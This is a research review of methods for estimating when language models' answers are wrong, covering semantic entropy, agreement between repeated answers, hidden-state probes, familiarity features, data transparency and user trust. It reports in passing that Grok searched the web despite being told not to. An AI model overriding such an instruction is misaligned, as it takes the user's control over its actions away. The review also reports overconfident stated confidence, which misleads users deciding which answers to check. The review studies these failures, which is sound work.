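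In practice, randomness seems to be the smaller problem. Damani and colleagues found that their trained model usually stated similar confidence when it assessed the same answer several times. Ghosh and Panday set the temperature to zero, which largely removes the randomness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged 99.9% confidence on TriviaQA with 60% of its answers right. Presenting an answer as the user's changes the stated confidence a great deal even though the question and answer stay the same, which is harder to reconcile with a stable credence.

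How well a model's stated confidence predicts its errors doesn't settle whether that confidence reflects a credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street cite Lin and colleagues' point that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. A poorly calibrated model could still have credences, since people have beliefs and are often overconfident. Keeling and Street accept that this question doesn't matter if the aim is only to get calibrated estimates. A user deciding which answers to check can therefore rely on the stated confidence if it has predicted errors well on similar questions.

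The philosophical question matters more in practice for new kinds of question, where nobody has tested the model's stated confidence. If a model had learned to report a general sense of what it knows, its calibration should carry over from one task to another. The evidence from RLCR is mixed. On unfamiliar tasks, the model could still rank its answers about as well as on familiar ones (AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.69), but its percentages were no longer accurate (ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21).

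## Agreement between repeated answers, and internal signs of knowledge

A user can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times. If the answers keep changing, the model is probably guessing. In most tests, this method ranks answers by reliability better than stated confidence or token probability does, but it fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Signals inside the model reveal some of those errors, although they seem to reflect how well the model can recall a subject more than whether its answer is true.

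### Semantic entropy

The main early test of this idea was *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (correct) one time and KRAS G12D another, depending only on random sampling.

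The method has three steps. First, a program samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. Next, it groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do, and a second language model judges this. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), over all meanings c

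where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The main version calculates p(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the fraction of the ten answers in each group, needs only the text of the answers, and works about as well.

If the ten answers split 8-1-1, the entropy is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

If they split 4-3-3, it is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

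Semantic confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated in base models, uses only the share of answers in the largest group. The two measures can rank questions differently:

| Split of ten answers | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8-1-1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5-5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5-1-1-1-1-1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 4-3-3 | 0.4 | 1.09 |

Entropy isn't a probability, so a user can rank answers by it but can't tell from it how likely an answer is to be wrong. It also describes the question as a whole, so in the 8-1-1 case, an answer from the group of eight and an answer from a group of one both get 0.64.

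Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models on five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, and entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. The results were stable across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

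The weakest step in semantic entropy is grouping answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program grouped them separately and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Longer texts need more preparation, because two versions of a biography may cover different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims about 21 people, semantic entropy detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

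### The consistency hypothesis

Methods of this kind assume that right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements about repeated answers to one question:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
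- Sim-Separate: right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a right answer is more similar to all the other answers than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any can be used without knowing which answers are right, and it is also the easiest to violate. Suppose a model says eight times that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and twice that he was born in Honolulu. Sim-Correct holds because the two "Honolulu" answers match each other and no "Chicago" answer matches them. But Sim-Any fails because each "Chicago" answer matches seven of the other nine answers, while each "Honolulu" answer matches only one, so the wrong answer looks more reliable.

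The researchers sampled 30 answers per question on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. They usually measured similarity by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. All three statements held on average on every dataset, but less reliably for single questions. On one set of search questions, the researchers had to pool about five questions at a time before a statistical test confirmed Sim-Any in 60% of the groups.

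They then used an answer's average similarity to the others as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA and up to 0.85 on CoQA, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for average token probability. The researchers graded these answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which may favour a confidence score that is also based on word overlap. The database queries avoid this problem because the researchers checked them by running them. On those queries, the AUROC was 0.76 for similarity and 0.62 for token probability.

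The paper's claim to beat an earlier agreement measure, eccentricity, is less convincing. It reports an AUROC for eccentricity of 0.18 on CoQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA. Scores so far below 0.5 suggest that the ranking was reversed. Flipping it would give 0.82 and 0.80, close to the new method's scores.

All three statements held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on the database task than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model's wrong answers less varied. If so, post-training could improve accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to detect by comparing repeated answers.

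### Agreement in reasoning models

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers measured agreement by comparing one answer with 100 others. They also developed two methods that need less computation because they use only one answer to each new question.

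| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability of the final answer | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected using agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained to predict agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 |

Agreement ranked answers much better than any other signal, including a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong (0.732). To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the best of ten prompts for stated confidence.

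The methods that need less computation measure agreement across many questions. A developer can learn little about one question from whether two answers to it match, but the share of matches over many questions gives a good estimate of the agreement rate. Suppose that 100 answers each have a token probability of about 0.95 and that a second answer matches the first in 70 cases. The developer can then replace 0.95 with 0.70 for similar answers in future. This needs two answers to each of a few hundred questions in advance, but nobody has to mark them.

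Correcting token probabilities in this way greatly improved calibration, but they still ranked answers about as poorly as before. The other method ranked answers better because it used a classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of its response. This method worked almost as well with numbers from a separate small model that read the question and response, so a developer could use it with a commercial model that returns only text.

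Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the corrected confidence will match the agreement rate. They don't prove that it will match accuracy. At any level of confidence C,

|accuracy − C| ≤ |agreement − C| + |accuracy − agreement|

and the proof covers only the first term on the right. If a group of answers has 90% confidence and 90% agreement but only 60% of them are right, the method has done what it promises and is still overconfident by 30 points. This gap was larger for facts than for calculations. Agreement over 100 answers had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions.

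### Errors that a model repeats

If a model has learned one false answer to a question, its repeated answers will agree. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not cover consistent errors learned from training data, such as common misconceptions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

They sampled 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, plus one in which the model always chose the most probable token. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

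Repeated sampling may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models get larger. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 100 answers, while a large one makes 10 of each. Self-consistent errors make up a quarter of the small model's errors and half of the large model's.

The researchers then tested several signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built separate test sets in which the wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all inconsistent. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two sets of questions.

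| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary across repeated answers. It does slightly worse than guessing, since some right answers do vary. The drop in the other signals' performance is more informative. Token probability does close to no better than guessing, so combining it with repeated sampling would give a user little protection against these errors.

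The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will give the wrong answer in all 15 samples about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 98.8% (treating each answer as one token), and the chance of getting it in all 15 samples rises to 83%. A higher temperature would therefore reveal some of the errors in the study by making the repeated answers differ, but not those where the model gives almost no probability to any other answer.

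Different models usually make different self-consistent errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If most of these errors came from popular misconceptions, one might expect more overlap, since both models were probably trained on much of the same web text. Tan and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention misconceptions and post-training as possibilities.

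Because the overlap was low, they added a second model, which is given the question and the first model's answer. A probe on its internal states contributes to the score. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A probe on the larger Llama's states alone scored 0.874. Most of that gain may therefore have come from using a model that is better at science, and a developer who has such a model could ask it the question instead.

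### How a probe works

Probes did better than the other signals in this test because they use information that doesn't appear in the answer. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p(right) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the weighted total is 1, for example, the probe gives a 73% chance that the answer is right.

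To train a probe, researchers collect the model's answers to many questions, mark them right or wrong, and save the hidden state at one chosen token. They then adjust w and b until the probe's predictions fit the marks, leaving the model unchanged. They usually train one probe per layer, choose the best layer on a second set of questions, and report its score on a third. A harder test uses questions on another subject, because a probe may have learned only that the model is bad at certain kinds of questions, for example those about dates.

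The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. A probe at the end of the answer can respond to the model's answer, but one at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything. The earlier probe can therefore only estimate whether the model is likely to succeed, and it gives the same score to every answer the model might produce.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes of this second kind on three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the confidence the models stated in advance. A developer could use such a probe to send doubtful questions to a search engine before the model answers.

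Long reasoning makes it harder to predict from the question whether the model will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, had an AUROC of only 0.64 at the highest reasoning setting. A small neural network, which can combine the hidden state's values in more complicated ways, reached 0.76. But the network was worse than the linear probe at estimating how often the model would succeed, so some of the information may be missing from the hidden state and not just hard to extract. This is plausible because a model may find the solution or go wrong while it reasons.

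### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers have also identified parts of the hidden state that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the other names.

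They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. For each feature, they computed

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and looked for features with a high score on all four kinds of name. For unknown names they reversed the subtraction. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The second was also active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which resemble a real film and song. The best features were in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

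When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, the model refused almost every question and could refuse even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature also weakened the attention through which later layers retrieve facts about the name. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training probably taught the chat model to refuse by using a distinction that was already there.

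Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because any question activates features that lead it to reply that it lacks information. If the question contains a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features activate and suppress the refusal. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

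The mechanism can fail without any interference, because it responds to the name, not the particular fact. If the model recognises a person's name but has little information about them, the name may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. For instance, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write, but it declined the same request about a less well-known researcher. A refusal is therefore some evidence that the model lacks the information, but an answer about a familiar name is much weaker evidence that the model has it.

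This account is incomplete. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The study also covered a single model from 2024, and later models may work differently.

### From training frequency to familiarity

A name's effect on a model's hidden state may depend on how often the name occurs in the training corpus, so familiarity could be an internal signal of training frequency. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether this effect varies by degree or only separates known names from unknown ones.

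The study used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Twelve models each read short questions in Polish, such as "Who is …?", and a probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to estimate whether the name was real. In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Part of this separation may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the name scored 0.79.

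Among the real names, the probe's score rose with page views in models trained heavily on Polish. The rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 in the two Polish families, Bielik and PLLuM, but no more than 0.11 in the multilingual Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation stayed near zero in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after extra training on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1 8B. The architecture, tokens and size stayed the same, so the extra training probably caused the increase. But nobody counted how often each name appeared in the Polish text, so page views remain a proxy for frequency.

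The signal depends more on the name than on the language of the question. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same names, and vice versa, in six Bielik and Gemma models. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. This test was easy because the names and their spelling stayed the same. When both the language and the names were new, the probes kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma models.

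A comparison with semantic entropy shows that a model's familiarity with a name is still different from the correctness of its answers about that name. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating real names from invented ones and for separating right from wrong answers about real names.

| Model | Real or invented: probe | Real or invented: entropy | Right or wrong: probe | Right or wrong: entropy |
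|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The probe is clearly better at recognising invented names. Semantic entropy does badly there because a model's guesses can vary just as much about an obscure real person as about an invented one. Semantic entropy predicts errors more consistently across models. The 0.91 for Qwen3 is unreliable because the model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real names. The 0.41 for Gemma 4 reflects the scoring, which usually counted refusals as correct. Gemma 4 refused mainly when a name was unfamiliar, so low familiarity was associated with answers scored as correct.

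Familiarity also predicted errors beyond what page views could explain in the two models that Brzezinka checked. It is less clear whether familiarity is more useful than page views. Brzezinka describes the probe as the better filter for Bielik 11B, but reports error scores of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, where lower is better.

A model can contain this signal without it affecting what the model refuses. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 refused none of the 1,600 requests each received, including those about invented people. Gemma 4 refused 52% to 64% of requests about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals depend on the kind of subject as well as on familiarity. Shifting Gemma 4's hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them the other way cut refusals about unknown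 and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones.

### Cost and access

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to use without special access, but it multiplies the computation needed for every question. With a reasoning model, ten answers can require ten long chains of reasoning. Grouping those answers by meaning takes up to 90 further judgements, because if all ten differ, the program compares 45 pairs in both directions. Probes take little computation to run, but someone has to train them first, and they need hidden states, which users of most commercial models can't see.

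| Method | Work for each new question | Access needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from counts | About ten answers, plus grouping | Text only | None |
| Token probability corrected by agreement | One answer | Token probabilities | Two answers to each of a few hundred questions |
| Probe on the question | One reading of the question | Hidden states | Marked answers |
| Familiarity probe | One reading of the question | Hidden states | A list of real and invented names |
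| Probe on the answer | One answer | Hidden states | Marked answers |
| Probe with a second model | One answer, which the second model also reads | Hidden states, usually of both models | Marked answers |

Only the probes applied to the question can trigger a search or a refusal before the model answers. The other methods can only flag an answer afterwards, but they can take into account what the model said.

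### Truth or recall?

The evidence suggests that probes respond mostly to how easily a model recalls an answer. A probe that detected truth should identify easily recalled false answers as false, as well as wrong guesses. But probes had trouble with the strongly associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, and an ordinary truth probe classified as true most of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues had trained into a model. In an example from the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model was asked in Arabic and confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the familiarity features affected this wrong answer in the same way as right ones.

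Tan and colleagues report more favourable results. Their probes reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on errors that the model repeated every time, so the hidden states contained some information that agreement did not reveal. But the team trained the probes specifically on such errors. The probes may also have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, which would help within one dataset without showing whether a particular answer is true. The probes' AUROC on these errors fell to 0.75 when the training questions came from the other dataset.

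Studies disagree about how well probes transfer to new subjects. The trivia probes in *No Answer Needed* worked on other factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues' probe scored 0.687 on average, well below semantic entropy, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The low scores may be partly because they trained a simple classifier on 400 questions and used only the model's final hidden state, whereas Tan and colleagues used a small neural network and chose the best layer. A probe's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Before relying on a probe for questions about local by-laws, for example, a developer would need a sample of the model's answers about by-laws, already marked right or wrong.

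## Checking answers from a deployed system

Researchers who test probes or count co-occurrences mostly work with open models and public corpora. A user of a commercial assistant sees only its answers and perhaps some links. A developer who pays for API access to the same model may see a little more.

| Signal | Chat user | Developer using a commercial model | Developer running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
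| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between answers | Yes, by asking again in new chats | Yes | Yes |
| Token probability | No | Depends on the model and provider | Yes |
| Internal states | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Training frequency | By proxy | By proxy | Directly, if the corpus is public |

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish about their main model. Five concern the make-up of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can access or recreate it. Companies disclosed 15% of these on average, the lowest score for any area. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none, while IBM disclosed all five. The average score over all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025,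 but part of that drop may come from a harder test, since 55 items were new and the researchers made others stricter.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their training data, but a user would have to search the text itself to find out how often a particular village appears in it. Fine-tuning data is often public while the base model's data stays proprietary, as Blankvoort (2026) notes in *Assessing data transparency*. But models learn most of their facts in pretraining, so the fine-tuning data is less useful here. Legal pressure has not yet solved the problem, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. For now, outsiders have to estimate how often a topic appears from page views or from counts in an open corpus.

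Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. OpenAI provides them for some models, but a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Access can also depend on which interface a developer uses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that token probabilities were unavailable through Gemini's own interface but available through Vertex AI, another Google service.

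Token probabilities, where available, may barely differ between answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) tested nine models, and only two returned token probabilities. Between 65% and 94% of the scores from those two were above 0.99. Rounding such scores to four decimal places leaves many answers tied.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model's training data is public, users can read it as well as count how often a topic appears in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights phrases in an open OLMo model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

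The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool infini-gram has indexed the corpus in advance. Its index lists the trillions of positions in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows each one. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this order. An entry just before or after that place shares the most opening words with this text, so one lookup is enough. The program does this for every starting word in parallel.

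Most replies contain many short matches, such as "one of the most", that reveal nothing. OLMoTrace therefore scores each matching phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

score = f(t1) × f(t2) × … × f(tn)

where f(t) is the share of the corpus that consists of token t. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus score one in a million, while three that each make up 0.01% score one in a trillion. The tool keeps the lowest scores, which belong to long or unusual phrases, and retains about one phrase for every 20 tokens in the reply. It then shows up to ten documents for each phrase, with the most relevant first.

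In one example, OLMo's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool finds that wording in the training data, and the user can open the document and see which website it came from. A reader can often tell whether a phrase comes from an encyclopedia, a novel or a joke, which a frequency count can't show.

The researchers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. An answer that repeats a common misconception will match many documents, and a correct answer may match none if its wording is new. The tool would also work for a commercial model, but only if the company that holds the training data chose to run it.

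### An engineer's proposal to combine the signals

In 2025, an aerospace engineer proposed that AI companies attach labels to answers in critical uses, much as engineers state the limits of their models. An aerodynamic model that agrees with wind-tunnel data between Mach 0.7 and 0.85 is trustworthy in that range, and anyone who uses it at Mach 1.2 knows they are extrapolating. The proposal asks three questions about each answer and gives each label an illustrative confidence:

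| Question | Labels |
|---|---|
| How much training data covers the topic? | Much 95%, some 66%, little 33% |
| Does the question fall within the range of the training data, and close to it? | Within and close 95%, within but far 75%, outside but close 50%, outside and far 25% |
| Does the answer stay the same when the question changes slightly? | Stable 95%, some variation 75%, unstable 50% |

The overall confidence is the product of the three. Suppose a user lists some symptoms and asks whether they have Lyme disease. Medical text about the disease is plentiful (95%), but the particular combination of symptoms lies outside the data and far from it (25%), and the answers vary because the symptoms fit several conditions (50%). This gives

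0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.119, or about 12%

For the question about the minimum wire gauge in a 20-amp circuit, all three labels are 95% and their product is 86%. The engineer then considers both the chance of an error and its consequences, and rates the Lyme question as high risk and the wiring question as medium risk.

The 12% is not the probability that the diagnosis is right. Multiplying gives a probability when an answer needs several separate things to go right, as in

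P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This would suit a calculation with three steps better than it suits coverage, closeness and stability, which are overlapping clues to the same event. A lack of relevant text can make answers unstable, in which case the Lyme score counts the same weakness twice.

Good clues also combine wrongly. Suppose 70% of all answers are right, and that answers with the best label on any one question are right 95% of the time. If the three best labels always occur together, the second and third add nothing, and answers with all three are right 95% of the time. If the labels are instead independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones, the odds of a right answer are

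(7/3) × (19 ÷ 7/3)³ ≈ 1,260 to 1

or about 99.9%. The product is 86%, lower than in either case. It is also the highest score the scheme can give, even for the capital of France.

The engineer acknowledged that the percentages were only illustrations and that the three factors depend on each other. A developer could measure the real values by checking 100 answers for each of the 36 combinations of labels, or 3,600 in total. Even then, the labels would miss some errors. A popular misconception is well covered, close to the training text and stable, so it would get the same 86% as the wire gauge.

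### Eight sports leagues

AI companies don't publish these labels, so in 2026 the engineer looked for substitutes that any user could obtain. The test covered eight sports leagues, from the National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league. The main question was how many hours of playing time there were in the season that ended in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists the answer, so the model has to find the number of games and do the arithmetic.

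Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered five times per league, with web search on and a new chat for every attempt. The engineer did this twice, for 320 answers in all. The engineer also asked another 320 questions with web search off, about the winning team's score in each league's final in five different years.

The analysis compared averages over each set of five answers to the main question, 64 sets in total:

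accuracy = average of 1 − |answer − truth| / truth

stability = 1 − (standard deviation of the answers / their mean)

Stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, with an R² of 0.02. In one case, Gemini stated 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% off. Stability was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.94. The engineer then removed the 12 sets where the model had declined to answer the simpler question about the final, on the theory that it had not learned about that league and season. For the remaining 52 sets, the R² for stability rose to 0.995.

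That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because accuracy and stability come from the same five answers. When most answers are right, one bad answer lowers both. The table shows this for a true value of 100:

| Five answers | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 50 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

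A straight line through the top three rows has an R² of 0.999, even though no model produced them. The experiment's answers were mostly of this kind, since 79% of them were within 2% of the truth. The correlation does show that the remaining errors were usually scattered instead of shared, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. But the most common answer in the second and third rows is exactly 100, which is correct, so a user who treated low stability as a warning would doubt a correct answer.

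A fairer test would use new questions and measure stability on some of the answers and accuracy on others. The engineer checked the trend on a second half of the data, where predictions were off by at most 3.6 percentage points. But that half covered the same leagues and questions, and the engineer again measured both accuracy and stability on the same answers.

The dangerous case in the bottom row of the table did occur. The five sets furthest from the trend all came from the Finnish league and the Swedish hockey league, and four of them were more consistent than accurate. In some of these, the model guessed the number of games instead of looking it up, and its guess was too high every time. The largest errors on the most famous league came from misreading the question, despite plenty of training data about the league. ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok each once gave the total length of the football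 games, including stoppages, instead of the playing time.

Removing the topics a model declined to answer eliminated the misleading cases in this experiment, but this filter depends on how readily a model declines. Claude and ChatGPT often declined when they lacked the information. Gemini always guessed, even about seasons after its training data ended, so the filter removed none of its answers. Grok sometimes searched the web even though it was told not to.

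Asking a simple question with a known answer is still an easy check. A wrong answer or a refusal is a good reason to distrust the model's recall of that topic, but a right answer is only weak evidence that the next one will be right, since a model can correctly name the winner of a final and still get the number of games in the season wrong.

### When the model searches the web

Web search changes what the signals mean, as the main questions in the sports experiment also show. Five matching answers suggest that a model without search has one dominant answer stored, but a model with search may only have found the same page five times. If the page a model relies on is wrong for 10% of questions and the model always copies it correctly, its repeated answers will agree on every question and be wrong on 10% of them. Token probability can also be high when the model copies a wrong answer from a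 page.

How often a topic appears in the training data matters less when the model can search for the facts. A model can answer a question about last week's council meeting, which its training data can't contain, if the minutes are online. But it still relies on its training to choose search terms and judge what it finds. Google's system, for example, advised putting glue on pizza because it failed to recognise that its source was a joke. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that chatbots still give wrong answers with web search turned on, and that users have to decide which answers to check.

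Search lets users check an answer by opening the linked page to see whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and who wrote it. If an answer has several links, users can also see whether the pages are independent or all repeat one source. The documents OLMoTrace shows look similar to these links, but OLMoTrace finds them after the model has answered, whereas a search system finds pages first and bases its answer on them.

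People seem to check an answer better with passages from the source document than with a model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated answers about documents, including some answers with known errors. Participants had the full document, passages picked out by a simple word-matching search, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They judged about as well with the passages as with the full document, and faster. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the model too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

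### How people read confidence

Even an accurate signal helps only if the user understands it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question and a model's answer with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

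| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the models too much. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Most participants also lacked expert knowledge, and those who judged short answers were told not to look anything up. The models are old, but participants struggled because the text gave them little to go on, and newer models write at least as fluently.

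In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

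The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these cases, people's trust was better calibrated and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Across these experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so a warning about a doubtful answer is of limited use to people who have no better source.

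*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on overconfident answers in other languages as well as English. Showing confidence as a number instead of a phrase may not solve this. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the whole answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between these readings in one interview. The first two readings differ greatly for a long answer. If each of ten sentences has an independent 90% chance of being right, about 90% of the text is accurate on average, but the chance that all of it is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

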